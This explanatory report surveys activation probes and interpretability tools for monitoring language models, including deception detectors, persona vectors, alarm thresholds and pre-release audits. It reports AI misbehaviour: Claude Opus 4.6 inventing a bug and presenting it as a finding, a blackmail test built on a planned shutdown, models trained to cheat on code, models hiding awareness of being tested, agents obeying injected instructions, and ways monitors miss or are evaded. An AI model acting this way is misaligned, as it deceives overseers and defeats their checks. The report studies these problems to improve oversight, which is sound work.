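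The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a text classifier on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in an earlier published system, but two intermediate versions in their results had rates of 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly lower than the final version's.

Hired attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than for any other version. They would have found between one and two at the previous version's rate, so the difference could easily be due to chance and is weak evidence of better security. None of them found a method that got detailed answers to all eight of the test's weapons questions.

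The Google and Anthropic results do not show which probe a developer should choose. Kramár and colleagues tested a simpler linear probe, based on earlier Anthropic work, with a moving average. It missed few long attacks but flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. They did not test probes that use every layer. Anthropic cut the exchanges in its jailbreak test to 20,000 tokens, far below the lengths at which Google's early probes failed.

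### Training runs

Developers can also monitor whether a model's character changes during fine-tuning. They run the same prompts through the model before and after, project both sets of activations onto a persona vector, and compare the averages. Anthropic tested persona vectors for this purpose on Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using datasets that induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Training on a dataset of wrong answers to maths problems made the model show all three traits, so the cause of a change is not always obvious from the data.

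The researchers say that movement along a persona vector correlates strongly with change in the matching trait. Anthropic's summary of the work gives no coefficients, so developers can't tell from it how large a movement should worry them.

The same vectors can flag data before training using the projection difference, which compares each training response with the one the model would have written itself. If a training response has a sycophancy score of 3 and the model's own response to the same prompt scores 1, the difference is 2, and training on the sample would push the model toward sycophancy. If the model's own response also scored 3, the difference would be 0, because the model already answers that way.

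Anthropic applied this method to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots. The researchers trained models on the samples with the highest projection differences, on those with the lowest, and on a random selection. Models trained on the highest samples showed more of the trait than those trained on the random selection, and models trained on the lowest usually showed less. This held even after a language model removed the samples that openly showed the trait.

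Some of the remaining samples would have been hard to pick out by reading them. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play had high sycophancy readings, for example, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. The test compared groups of samples, so it is better evidence for using probes to sort a dataset than for using them to reject any single conversation.

A developer who sees a warning can remove the data or change the training. Anthropic tried adding the unwanted persona vector to the activations during training. The vector already produces the trait that the data would otherwise teach, so training does less to build the trait into the model's weights. This limited the change in the model's character with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Steering against the trait after training also worked but made the model less capable. Anthropic's summary does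 not report using either method on Claude.

### Long conversations

A chatbot can also change character within a single conversation. Lu and colleagues measured this with a direction they call the Assistant Axis, the difference between a model's mean activations in its default role as a helpful assistant and in the many other roles they asked it to play. The reading falls as the model moves from its default character toward others, such as a ghost, a hermit or a bard.

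The team had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Readings stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. They moved much further from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed the model about its own consciousness.

Much of what looks like gradual drift on a chart reflects what the user has just written. A statistical model given only the latest user message could account for 53–77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reading had moved since the previous turn. A falling line may therefore show mainly that the conversation has turned to a different kind of subject. The user's influence isn't fully separate from the chatbot's, since users also react to what the chatbot has already told them.

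Requests for practical help can reverse a drop in the reading. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of insider information, and its reading dropped. It consistently answered unethical questions. After several ordinary questions about research and investing, the reading returned to the assistant range, and Qwen refused a request about fake passports in half of its attempts.

To test whether low readings predict harmful answers, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. They combined 2,750 opening turns with 440 harmful questions. The model gave harmful answers more often when the first-turn reading was further from the assistant end. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value, so the reading accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Some of the remaining variation depends on the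 character. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gives more harmful answers as a demon.

The same axis can be used to intervene. Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading τ and changed an activation h only when it fell below that value:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis with length 1. If τ is 5 and the reading h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the program adds 2v and the reading rises to 5. If the reading is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. They call this activation capping, although in this case it sets a floor. Applied to several layers at once, it reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. In its own account of the work, Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50%.

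Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced a public demonstration of the axis on Neuronpedia in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. The page, *Assistant Axis* (Lu, 2026), shows two chats with Llama 3.3 70B side by side, one with capping and one without, and a scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant". Visitors can open prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, or write their own. Chanin and colleagues invite visitors to try to break the capped model and warn that they may succeed.

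The demonstration is the closest public example of a conversation view for developers, but it is still research. Lu and colleagues propose real-time monitoring of deployed models as future work. They also note that none of the three models they studied was a frontier model and that simulated users may not behave like real ones.

### Rules that combine concepts

A single detector for a broad concept can respond to the wrong part of it. For example, one trained on hate speech may also flag a harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) divides such concepts into smaller ones, called cognitive elements, and combines them with rules, much as security teams combine signs of an intrusion. The prototype has 23 elements, including "threaten", "taxation", "build trust" and "payment tools".

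To train the detector, the team has a model revise short example texts while thinking about one element, and records what its attention layers add to the residual stream. A small neural network learns to estimate, from each new token's activations, the probability that each element is present. The system then checks which elements have appeared during the conversation. The rule for a tax scam is

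threaten AND taxation.

A conversation about tax deductions contains only the second element, so it raises no alarm. The romance scam rule requires emotional engagement, plus either trust-building or posing as a human, plus an instruction such as sending something or a mention of payment. When a rule is met, the screen can show which tokens contained which element, so a reviewer can see why the alarm went off.

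Explicit rules also let a reviewer see and dispute policy choices, which is much harder with a single trained classifier. For example, the prototype's rule for elections is "create content" AND "electoral politics", which treats propaganda and a neutral explanation of voting the same way, though an organisation could adopt that policy deliberately.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B. The average AUROC was 0.99, and the false-positive rate on harmless conversations about closely related subjects rounded to zero. A classifier trained on each kind of misuse as a whole had an average AUROC of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 7%.

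However, GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and these test conversations. On two existing datasets, DialogueSum and UltraChat, the false-positive rates were 0.8% and 8.8%. Some false positives may have occurred because the test usually counted an element from anywhere in the conversation, so two unrelated passages could together satisfy a rule. At 8.8%, the system would flag about one in eleven harmless conversations, which is too many for a developer to block flagged conversations automatically.

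GPT-4, used as a text classifier with a description of each kind of misuse, did as well as GAVEL on plain conversations. When the team padded harmful conversations with harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that reinforce delusions and 15% for election content, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. GAVEL added less than 1% to the time Mistral-7B needed for each token.

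Developers can change a GAVEL rule without new training if its elements already exist. They need new training to add an element, and each model needs its own detector, though they can reuse the example texts. Rozenfeld and colleagues have released the code and an editor, GAVEL Studio, in which a user describes a violation and a language model drafts the elements, rules and training texts. They present GAVEL as a first step and do not report its use in a commercial product.

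### Audits before release

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with several ways of examining the model's internals in its alignment assessment, the search for signs that the model might act against its developers' intentions. Two of them were "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and features like those Neuronpedia displays. These are tools for investigators, and a probe dashboard would need only a small part of their output.

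A model's awareness that it is being tested received particular attention. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell evaluations from real use "even when this awareness is not verbalized".

Anthropic used steering to check whether the audit's results depended on the model knowing that it was being tested. It suppressed the model's internal representations of this awareness and repeated several evaluations, including tests for deception, sycophancy and harmful behaviour by autonomous agents. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the awareness did not yet distort the results much, and expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

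Probe readings are only loosely connected to the release decision. Anthropic reports that some kinds of misbehaviour had increased, such as the ability to conceal sabotage, but that none had reached a level that affected its deployment assessment. It bases that conclusion on the assessment as a whole rather than on any single internal measurement. In the card for the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic again describes probing activations for signs of concerning behaviour or reasoning, as it had for Claude Mythos Preview. This suggests that probe readings are becoming a regular part of its audits.

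## What does a high or low reading show about the model?

When a gauge labelled "deception" rises, a viewer might conclude that the model's activations contain information about deception, that the model is using this information, or that the model is about to deceive someone. Evidence for one does not establish the others. For example, a model that summarises a spy novel has to represent deception and uses that representation to get the plot right, but it doesn't deceive anyone.

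### Presence, use and behaviour

If a probe predicts the labels of held-out examples, which were not used to train it, that is evidence that the information is present in the model. High accuracy can still mislead, because the same words often occur in both the training and held-out examples, and a probe can memorise their labels. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word an arbitrary label, such as 1 for "table" and 0 for "river", and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 60% on this control task, memorisation is unlikely to explain its success, but a control score of 93% would make the 95% weak evidence about the model.

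Information can be present without affecting what the model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude models, describes probes as correlational for this reason, and Belinkov made a similar point in a 2022 review of probing. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too. They can steer the model, or they can ablate a concept direction, which means removing it from the activations. If v is a concept direction of length 1, ablation replaces each activation h with

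h − (h·v)v.

Removing the component of h = (3, 2) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 2). The reading along v falls from 3 to 0, and the component perpendicular to v stays at 2.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) cite a study of refusal as an example of how to do this well. The study's researchers found a candidate direction for refusal in several open models, and when they ablated it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. Scores on general capability tests barely changed, so the ablation had not simply damaged the models.

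The best direction for reading a concept is often a poor one for changing it. In the earlier two-number example, logistic regression used the weights (1, −1) to cancel the effect of formality. Adding (1, −1) to an activation would also lower the second number, even though sycophancy never lowers it. For this reason, TalkTuner uses different probes for reading and control. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between detecting deception and controlling it. A direction that fails for steering may still work for a gauge, but the designer has no evidence that the gauge tracks something the model uses.

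An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because a model can represent a concept in many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise deceptive arguments, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in two larger models. Ablating one of them might change nothing because the model can rely on the rest.

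The claim that a model will act on a concept is a forecast, so researchers have to record the reading first and then observe what the model does. A blackmail test by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a plausible forecast can fail badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to company emails that revealed an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The researchers used a method that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. Before the model had written anything, the lists included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs across six versions of the scenario, although a reviewer could easily have taken those words as a reason to intervene.

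The lists also included "fake" and "fictional", and in this case the researchers showed that the model was using the concept by ablating the directions for about 30 such words and word fragments. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore helped to prevent blackmail, but it wasn't the only thing preventing it, since the model made no attempt in the other 93% of runs.

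Other readings predict behaviour to some extent. For example, the Assistant Axis partly predicted harmful answers in the next turn. Such predictions may be good enough to decide which conversations to look at first.

The strength of evidence needed depends on the decision. Gupta and colleagues argue that observing a behaviour can justify monitoring and further investigation, but a safety case that must hold under new conditions needs causal evidence. To the objection that demanding rigour could delay action against serious risks, they reply that people may act on uncertain evidence as long as they don't describe it as settled. A reviewer can therefore decide to read a conversation because its deception reading is high, but would need much stronger evidence to report that the model intended to deceive.

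### Deception or the topic of lying?

A confound is something that occurs alongside the concept in the training data and can produce the same reading. Suppose a developer trains a deception probe with fabricated alibis as the deceptive examples and correct invoice totals as the honest ones. The alibis contain words such as "secret" and "pretend", so the probe can learn to respond to the topic of lying instead of deception itself. The table shows the readings such a probe would give for four replies.

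| Reply | Deceptive? | About lying? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fabricated alibi | Yes | Yes | High |
| A history of con artists | No | Yes | High |
| A falsified invoice total | Yes | No | Low |
| A correct invoice total | No | No | Low |

If the test set also contains only alibis and correct totals, the probe will have an AUROC of 1. To reveal the mistake, a test set needs honest replies about lying, such as the histories, and lies about ordinary subjects, such as the falsified totals.

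In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for simple factual statements, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. They trained another probe on role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. The researchers then tested the probes on cases where a model deceived without being told to, such as a scenario about insider trading. This is a harder test than held-out examples of the same kind. However, they acknowledged that their probes could respond to deception-related topics instead of deception.

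Gupta and colleagues later tested both probes on replies that were honest in context, such as when the model played "wrong answers only" or acted as an actor rehearsing a student's excuse to a teacher. The false-positive rates were between 87% and 100% for sarcasm, wrong-answer games, counterfactuals and recited lines. They stayed below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a character's lie, or spoke as an alien who had just arrived on Earth. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe raised false alarms in 96% of cases and the probe built from facts in only 4%.

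Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes were not detecting an intention to deceive, and suggest that they responded to role-play, false statements or deceptive subject matter. None of these alone explains all the results. The translated and paraphrased lines conveyed the same kind of lie as the recited ones but raised far fewer alarms, and the sarcastic replies raised many alarms without casting the model as a character. The test may also have put the probe built from facts at a disadvantage, because it was trained on activations from unfinished statements, whereas Gupta and colleagues averaged its scores over entire replies.

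Researchers also disagree about which cases count as errors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently asserts as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By that definition, a probe should flag false medical claims from a model playing a medieval physician. Gupta and colleagues, however, counted an alarm about their medieval peasant as a false positive. Each choice suits a different purpose. False medical advice can harm a user whatever role the model is playing, but a reviewer looking for a scheming model gains little from an alarm about role-play. Viewers of a gauge labelled "deception" can't tell from the label which definition the designer used.

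Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, pairing a correct answer from the default assistant with a false one from a character such as a flat-earther, an astrologer or a citizen in Orwell's *1984*. In the simplest test, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the prompt. The team also ran a test with both answers placed after the character prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly in this second test.

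To find out what the probes had learned, the team built three datasets in which truth and a possible confound pointed in opposite directions:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually give true answers, so a probe may learn to detect how likely an answer is. The prompt described a scoring rule that rewards false answers and gave examples that followed it, which made a false answer more likely than a true one.
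- **A character's belief.** The prompt described a character who privately believes something false but may or may not state it. A probe that tracks agreement with the character will treat the false answer as true.
- **Compliance with instructions.** The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, and the false one, "[11]", followed it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. This suggests that better training data can remove known confounds. But the same team designed the probe and the tests, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

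The difference between instructed and spontaneous deception matters even more for monitoring. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B, but more than 90% of the deceptive responses came from prompts that told the model to deceive. When the two kinds were analyzed separately, the AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception and only 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous deception. There were too few spontaneous cases to lower the overall figure much, but they are the ones a developer would most want a gauge to catch.

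A single deception gauge may also combine types of deception that need separate probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares the scores of probes for different types of deception in Gemma-2-9B and argues for probes that target particular types. *AgentDecept* (2026) uses separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold allowed alarms on 2% of neutral turns. When the threshold allowed alarms on 1%, it detected 18.9%. A combined detector for all three types had a lower AUROC, 0.943. Most of its positive cases were falsification, so the results provide less evidence about concealment and equivocation.

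### What activations can add to the text

The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of what Gemini had done. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal state and was in effect a text classifier built on GLM. Its high AUROC shows that a probe can detect deception very well using only information in the transcript.

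Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out a general limit on what activations can add. Let O be everything an observer can see at the time of the reading, A the activation, and Y the outcome to predict, such as whether the model will refuse. If O includes the model's full input, a model with fixed weights θ computes A from O:

A = f_θ(O).

For a given O, the activation can have only one value. Someone who already knows O and can do this calculation learns nothing new about Y from A. In the notation of information theory,

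I(Y; A | O) = 0,

where the left side is the information that A adds about Y for an observer who already has O. Any rule h that uses the activation is also a rule that uses the text, h(f_θ(O)). An ideal observer with the full input and the model's weights could therefore match every possible probe.

The argument depends on O containing everything the model has processed. If a text classifier does not receive the system prompt or a tool result, the activations can carry information that the classifier lacks. Gao asks researchers to state such omissions, because otherwise a probe may seem to reveal a hidden state when it only reflects text the classifier never received.

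But no real text classifier is an ideal observer. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) note that anyone with the model can reconstruct its activations by running the text through it again. But they argue that a separate classifier can't get the same features directly and efficiently from the text. They tested this on hallucinations, meaning statements that a given source doesn't support, even if they are true. Annotators marked these in news summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions, including many written by Llama-2-13B.

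The probes outperformed several other detection methods and an expert annotator at judging whole responses. They reached 95% of their best performance by the fourth layer. But they did poorly on tasks other than the one they were trained on, and probes trained on artificially edited examples were worse at detecting the model's own mistakes. Their advantage over other methods therefore applies only to text that resembles the training data.

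Another argument for probes is that they need little extra computation, because they reuse activations the model has to compute anyway. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Gao found that copying one layer's activations caused no measurable delay for a single input and added 0.067% to the time for a batch of eight. These figures exclude the probe's own small calculation.

The strongest argument for probes is that they could catch deception that a reader could not recognise from the transcript. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests several such cases. In one, the researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model had answered with the same letter in all ten attempts. They treated that letter as the model's belief, then added a hint favouring a different answer. If the model switched, they labelled its response deceptive. They sampled up to 16 responses to each hinted prompt to get an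 honest and a deceptive response to the same question, which left 197 to 601 questions per model. Another case uses politically censored answers from a large Qwen model, judged by a Claude model that does not share the censorship.

The paper concludes that probes can catch deception that a model does not put into words. This is compatible with Gao's argument, because an observer with the model's weights could remove the hint, ask the question ten more times and notice the change in the answers. A text classifier that receives only the transcript can't do this, and a probe might detect the change with much less computation. The label "deceptive" is disputable, though, because a hint can also serve as evidence. Some models may have switched answers because the hint changed which answer they represented as correct.

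Researchers need a fair text-only comparison to show that activations help. Under the rules Gao proposes, the text classifier gets everything visible up to the probe's reading and nothing later. If the probe reads an activation before the reply begins, a classifier that also receives the reply is solving an easier problem. Researchers have to state what kind of classifier they used and how much training data and computation it had. They also need to keep all versions of the same request together in either the training or the test data, and calculate uncertainty over independent requests, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent.

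Activations will seem more valuable when compared with a word-counting program than with a capable language model, so the choice of classifier matters. In Gao's experiments, adding activations improved on the chosen text classifiers in two of four settings. Gao calls such a gain "restricted predictive value" because it holds only relative to that classifier. The gain doesn't show that the activations contain privileged information, or that a probe is more efficient, unless the two methods had comparable resources.

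### What a low reading means

A low reading means that an activation does not extend far in the direction the designer chose. The concept may be absent, or the dashboard may have no gauge for it. For example, the six pairs of traits in the MIT interface do not include manipulation, so a manipulative reply could leave the whole chart looking normal.

The model may also represent the concept in a way that the probe can't read. In the modular arithmetic experiment by Saurez and colleagues, the linear probe was about 20% accurate, which was well above the 1% expected from guessing among 97 possible answers but far below the network's own accuracy. The probe had found some of the information but missed most of what the network was using. Similarly, if a model encodes deception in dozens of directions, as Boxo and colleagues found, a gauge that follows one of them could stay low while others are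 active. Model size also matters, since their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters but reached 70–80% accuracy on those with more than 7 billion.

A probe may also miss a behaviour because the case falls outside its training data. Results in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* suggest that a probe trained on instructed lies can give a low reading for a spontaneous one. If a developer optimises a model against a probe's reading, the model can learn to keep the behaviour while changing its activations, which makes the reading uninformative.

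A low reading is more reassuring when the probe has a higher detection rate. Suppose a probe detects 20% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies. Readings then fall below the threshold for 80% of lies and 99% of honest replies, so a low reading multiplies the odds of a lie by 80/99, or about 0.8. If the probe detected 95% of lies, the multiplier would be 5/99, or about 0.05. That detection rate has to be measured on lies like those the developer is worried about, because a high rate for instructed lies gives little reassurance about spontaneous ones.

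### Reading concepts that nobody listed

Gurnee and colleagues address part of this problem with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which produced the word lists in the blackmail test. The lens scores every token in the model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model to produce that token, now or later, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. A designer therefore doesn't have to choose a concept or collect labelled examples.

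To build the lens, the researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the stream at the final layer. If h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where t′ is the same token or a later one. Each entry in this table of numbers gives the change in one number of the final stream for a small change in one number at layer ℓ. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, so it reflects what an activation generally leads the model to say, not its effect in a single context. To read a new activation h, the program calculates

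W_U · norm(J_ℓ h),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W_U is the final multiplication that gives every token a score. After the researchers have built J_ℓ, each reading takes one additional matrix multiplication per layer.

The lists can show a change of plan before it is visible in the text. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in the core of an operating system. It failed, and decided to insert a fabricated bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the list at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

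Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that earlier researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They gave it an ordinary request for a program that checks credit-card numbers and forced its reply to begin with "I". At the start of the reply, the lens's list included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The list for a comparison model without this training included "code" and "request". Safety training weakened the signal without removing it. On prompts that did not involve coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem, so a developer who checked only such prompts would have missed it.

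The readings still need interpretation. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 was in an artificial scenario, when another Claude model encountered fabricated search results, and when Opus 4.6 invented its bug. The word alone does not show whether the model is deceiving someone or has noticed a deception. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, and it covers only those that a single token can name, so "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in material that a model reads) appears as two separate words. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists and have not measured how often this happens.

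Most of what a model computes is also missing from these lists. The lens typically detects about 25 active directions at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explain. It detects little in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that routine computations can bypass the representations the lens detects, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might do the same. They recommend using the lens alongside other auditing tools and do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring.

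*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens as a somewhat biased linear approximation of everything the later layers do. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, the lens's average over future outputs mainly predicts a few concepts over a short horizon. This suggests that the lens is better suited to detecting what a model is about to say than a distant plan.

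The lens can show concepts that nobody listed in advance, but a designer who wants to turn the lists into a gauge must also choose which words to count, and the gauge's accuracy depends on that choice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested this with a model built to study unspoken awareness of being in a test. The researchers used lens readings from just before each reply to predict whether the model would produce a particular marker. With Anthropic's readout, the median AUROC over four sets of prompts was 0.531, barely better than chance. An extended word list raised the median to 0.717, with results ranging from 0.516 to 0.821 across the sets.

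## How many alarms are false, and where should the threshold be?

Even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms if the event it monitors is rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and a probe has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe flags 80 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.8% of the 10,079 alarms are true.

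The share is so low because of the base rate, which is how common the monitored event is among all cases. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

In the example, π is 0.0001. Better detection would hardly help, since catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise the share of alarms that are true only to 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more. At 0.1%, with detection still at 80%, there are about 1,000 false alarms and the share rises to about 7%. Half of the alarms would be true at a false-positive rate of 0.008%, but raising the threshold to reach that rate would also cause the probe to miss more harmful conversations.

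Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a site with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. Even if the software caught both, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be true. Axelsson expected security staff to ignore the alarms at that rate, but he did not measure this.

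The same calculation applies to current monitors. The system that Anthropic tested on Claude traffic flagged 0.05% of it for refusal. At that rate, it would flag 500 exchanges in a million. If 100 of the million were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

### What AUROC leaves out

The AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on how many harmless cases there are. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect mistakes in a model's tool calls, treats this as an advantage because it allows a fair comparison between models that make mistakes at different rates. But an operator who knows only the AUROC can't work out how many alarms will be false.

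Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting the share of alarms that are true against the detection rate. If a probe guesses at random, the expected share of true alarms equals the base rate, which is 0.01% in the example. The plot still has to use a realistic base rate, and a summary of the whole curve, such as the area under it, doesn't give the number of alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software for spotting early cancerous changes in the gullet, makes this point about the area under both precision-recall and ROC curves.

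The AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose 3% of harmless conversations score above every harmful one and the other 97% score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.97, yet any threshold with a false-positive rate below 3% detects no harmful conversations, while a slightly lower threshold would detect them all. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* came close to this pattern. It missed most of the 37 runs that contained falsification when the threshold allowed alarms on 1% of neutral turns, but detected all of them at 5%.

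Probes can still be the better choice at strict thresholds. In *Telling FIBS*, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after misbehaviour had begun than a text classifier built on the language model Kimi K3 did. The largest gap was 25 to 28 percentage points.

### Repeated checks and the alarm unit

An agent may call its model dozens of times during one task, and a monitor may check every call. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is

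1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 0.401.

About 40% of harmless tasks would therefore raise an alarm. With 20 checks, the share would be 64%. Keeping it at 5% with ten checks would require a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per check.

Real checks on one task are rarely independent, because they share most of their text. The proportion of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm stays at 5% if the same tasks set off every check, but reaches 50% if each check gives its false alarms on different tasks. Gao concludes that no amount of data on single checks can determine the rate per task, so developers have to measure whole tasks.

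The developer therefore has to decide on the unit for counting alarms before choosing a threshold. The unit can be a token, a message, a conversation or a task, depending on what one alarm interrupts or sends for review. If a reviewer reads the whole conversation whenever any message scores above the threshold, the unit is the conversation, and its score is the highest message score. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count errors this way in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, where a safe sequence counts as a false alarm if any step sets off the monitor.

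A false-alarm rate can depend heavily on whether alarms are counted per call or per episode. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) gave one AI agent a secret, such as a password-like token for deploying software, with instructions never to share it. A second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds. A linear probe read the first agent's activations before each reply or tool call to predict whether that call would leak the secret. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of calls in harmless episodes, the probe detected 82% of the leaking calls made by Qwen3-32B.

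That result looks usable for a single call. But stopping the agent at the first alarm would halt most harmless episodes, and Raghav found that adding a text monitor as a second check didn't solve the problem. The test also contained only 38 leaks, all of them exact strings in six artificial scenarios, so the detection rate in real workplaces could be quite different.

The *AgentDecept* results count detections per run but false positives per turn. Runs averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 2% false-positive rate per turn would lead to false alarms in about 28% of harmless 16-turn runs, and a 5% rate in about 56%. Detecting all 37 runs at the 5% threshold is much less impressive if more than half of the harmless runs also raise an alarm.

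### Four tests of alarm thresholds

Gao's audit tested thresholds chosen in advance, as a developer would have to choose them. For each of four tasks, Gao fitted monitors on one set of cases, chose thresholds on a second, and applied those thresholds unchanged to a third. The "5% threshold" was the lowest that gave 95% confidence, based on the second set, that no more than 5% of harmless units would raise an alarm. The "10% threshold" followed the same rule with a limit of 10%.

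The first task was to recognise high-stakes messages, and the second was to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The third used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Just after a Qwen agent had read such an instruction, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow it. The fourth task was to predict failures by an agent using web-based customer-management software.

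| Task and monitor | Alarm unit | AUROC | Detected at 5% threshold | False alarms at 5% threshold | Detected at 10% threshold | False alarms at 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages, activations and text | Message | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, activations and text | Request | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | Ten attempts at one case | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
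| AgentDojo, mean activation | Ten attempts at one case | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Web-task failures, last-token activation | Type of task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

On the first two tasks, AUROC was well above 0.9, but detection rates at the 5% threshold were 64% and 72%. Gao set the threshold for the high-stakes task using only 69 harmless messages. It was stricter than necessary, with an actual false-positive rate of 0.7% instead of 5%, so the probe missed some high-stakes messages. For the refusal test, Gao set the threshold using 372 harmless requests, and attributes the misses at the 5% threshold mainly to overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless cases.

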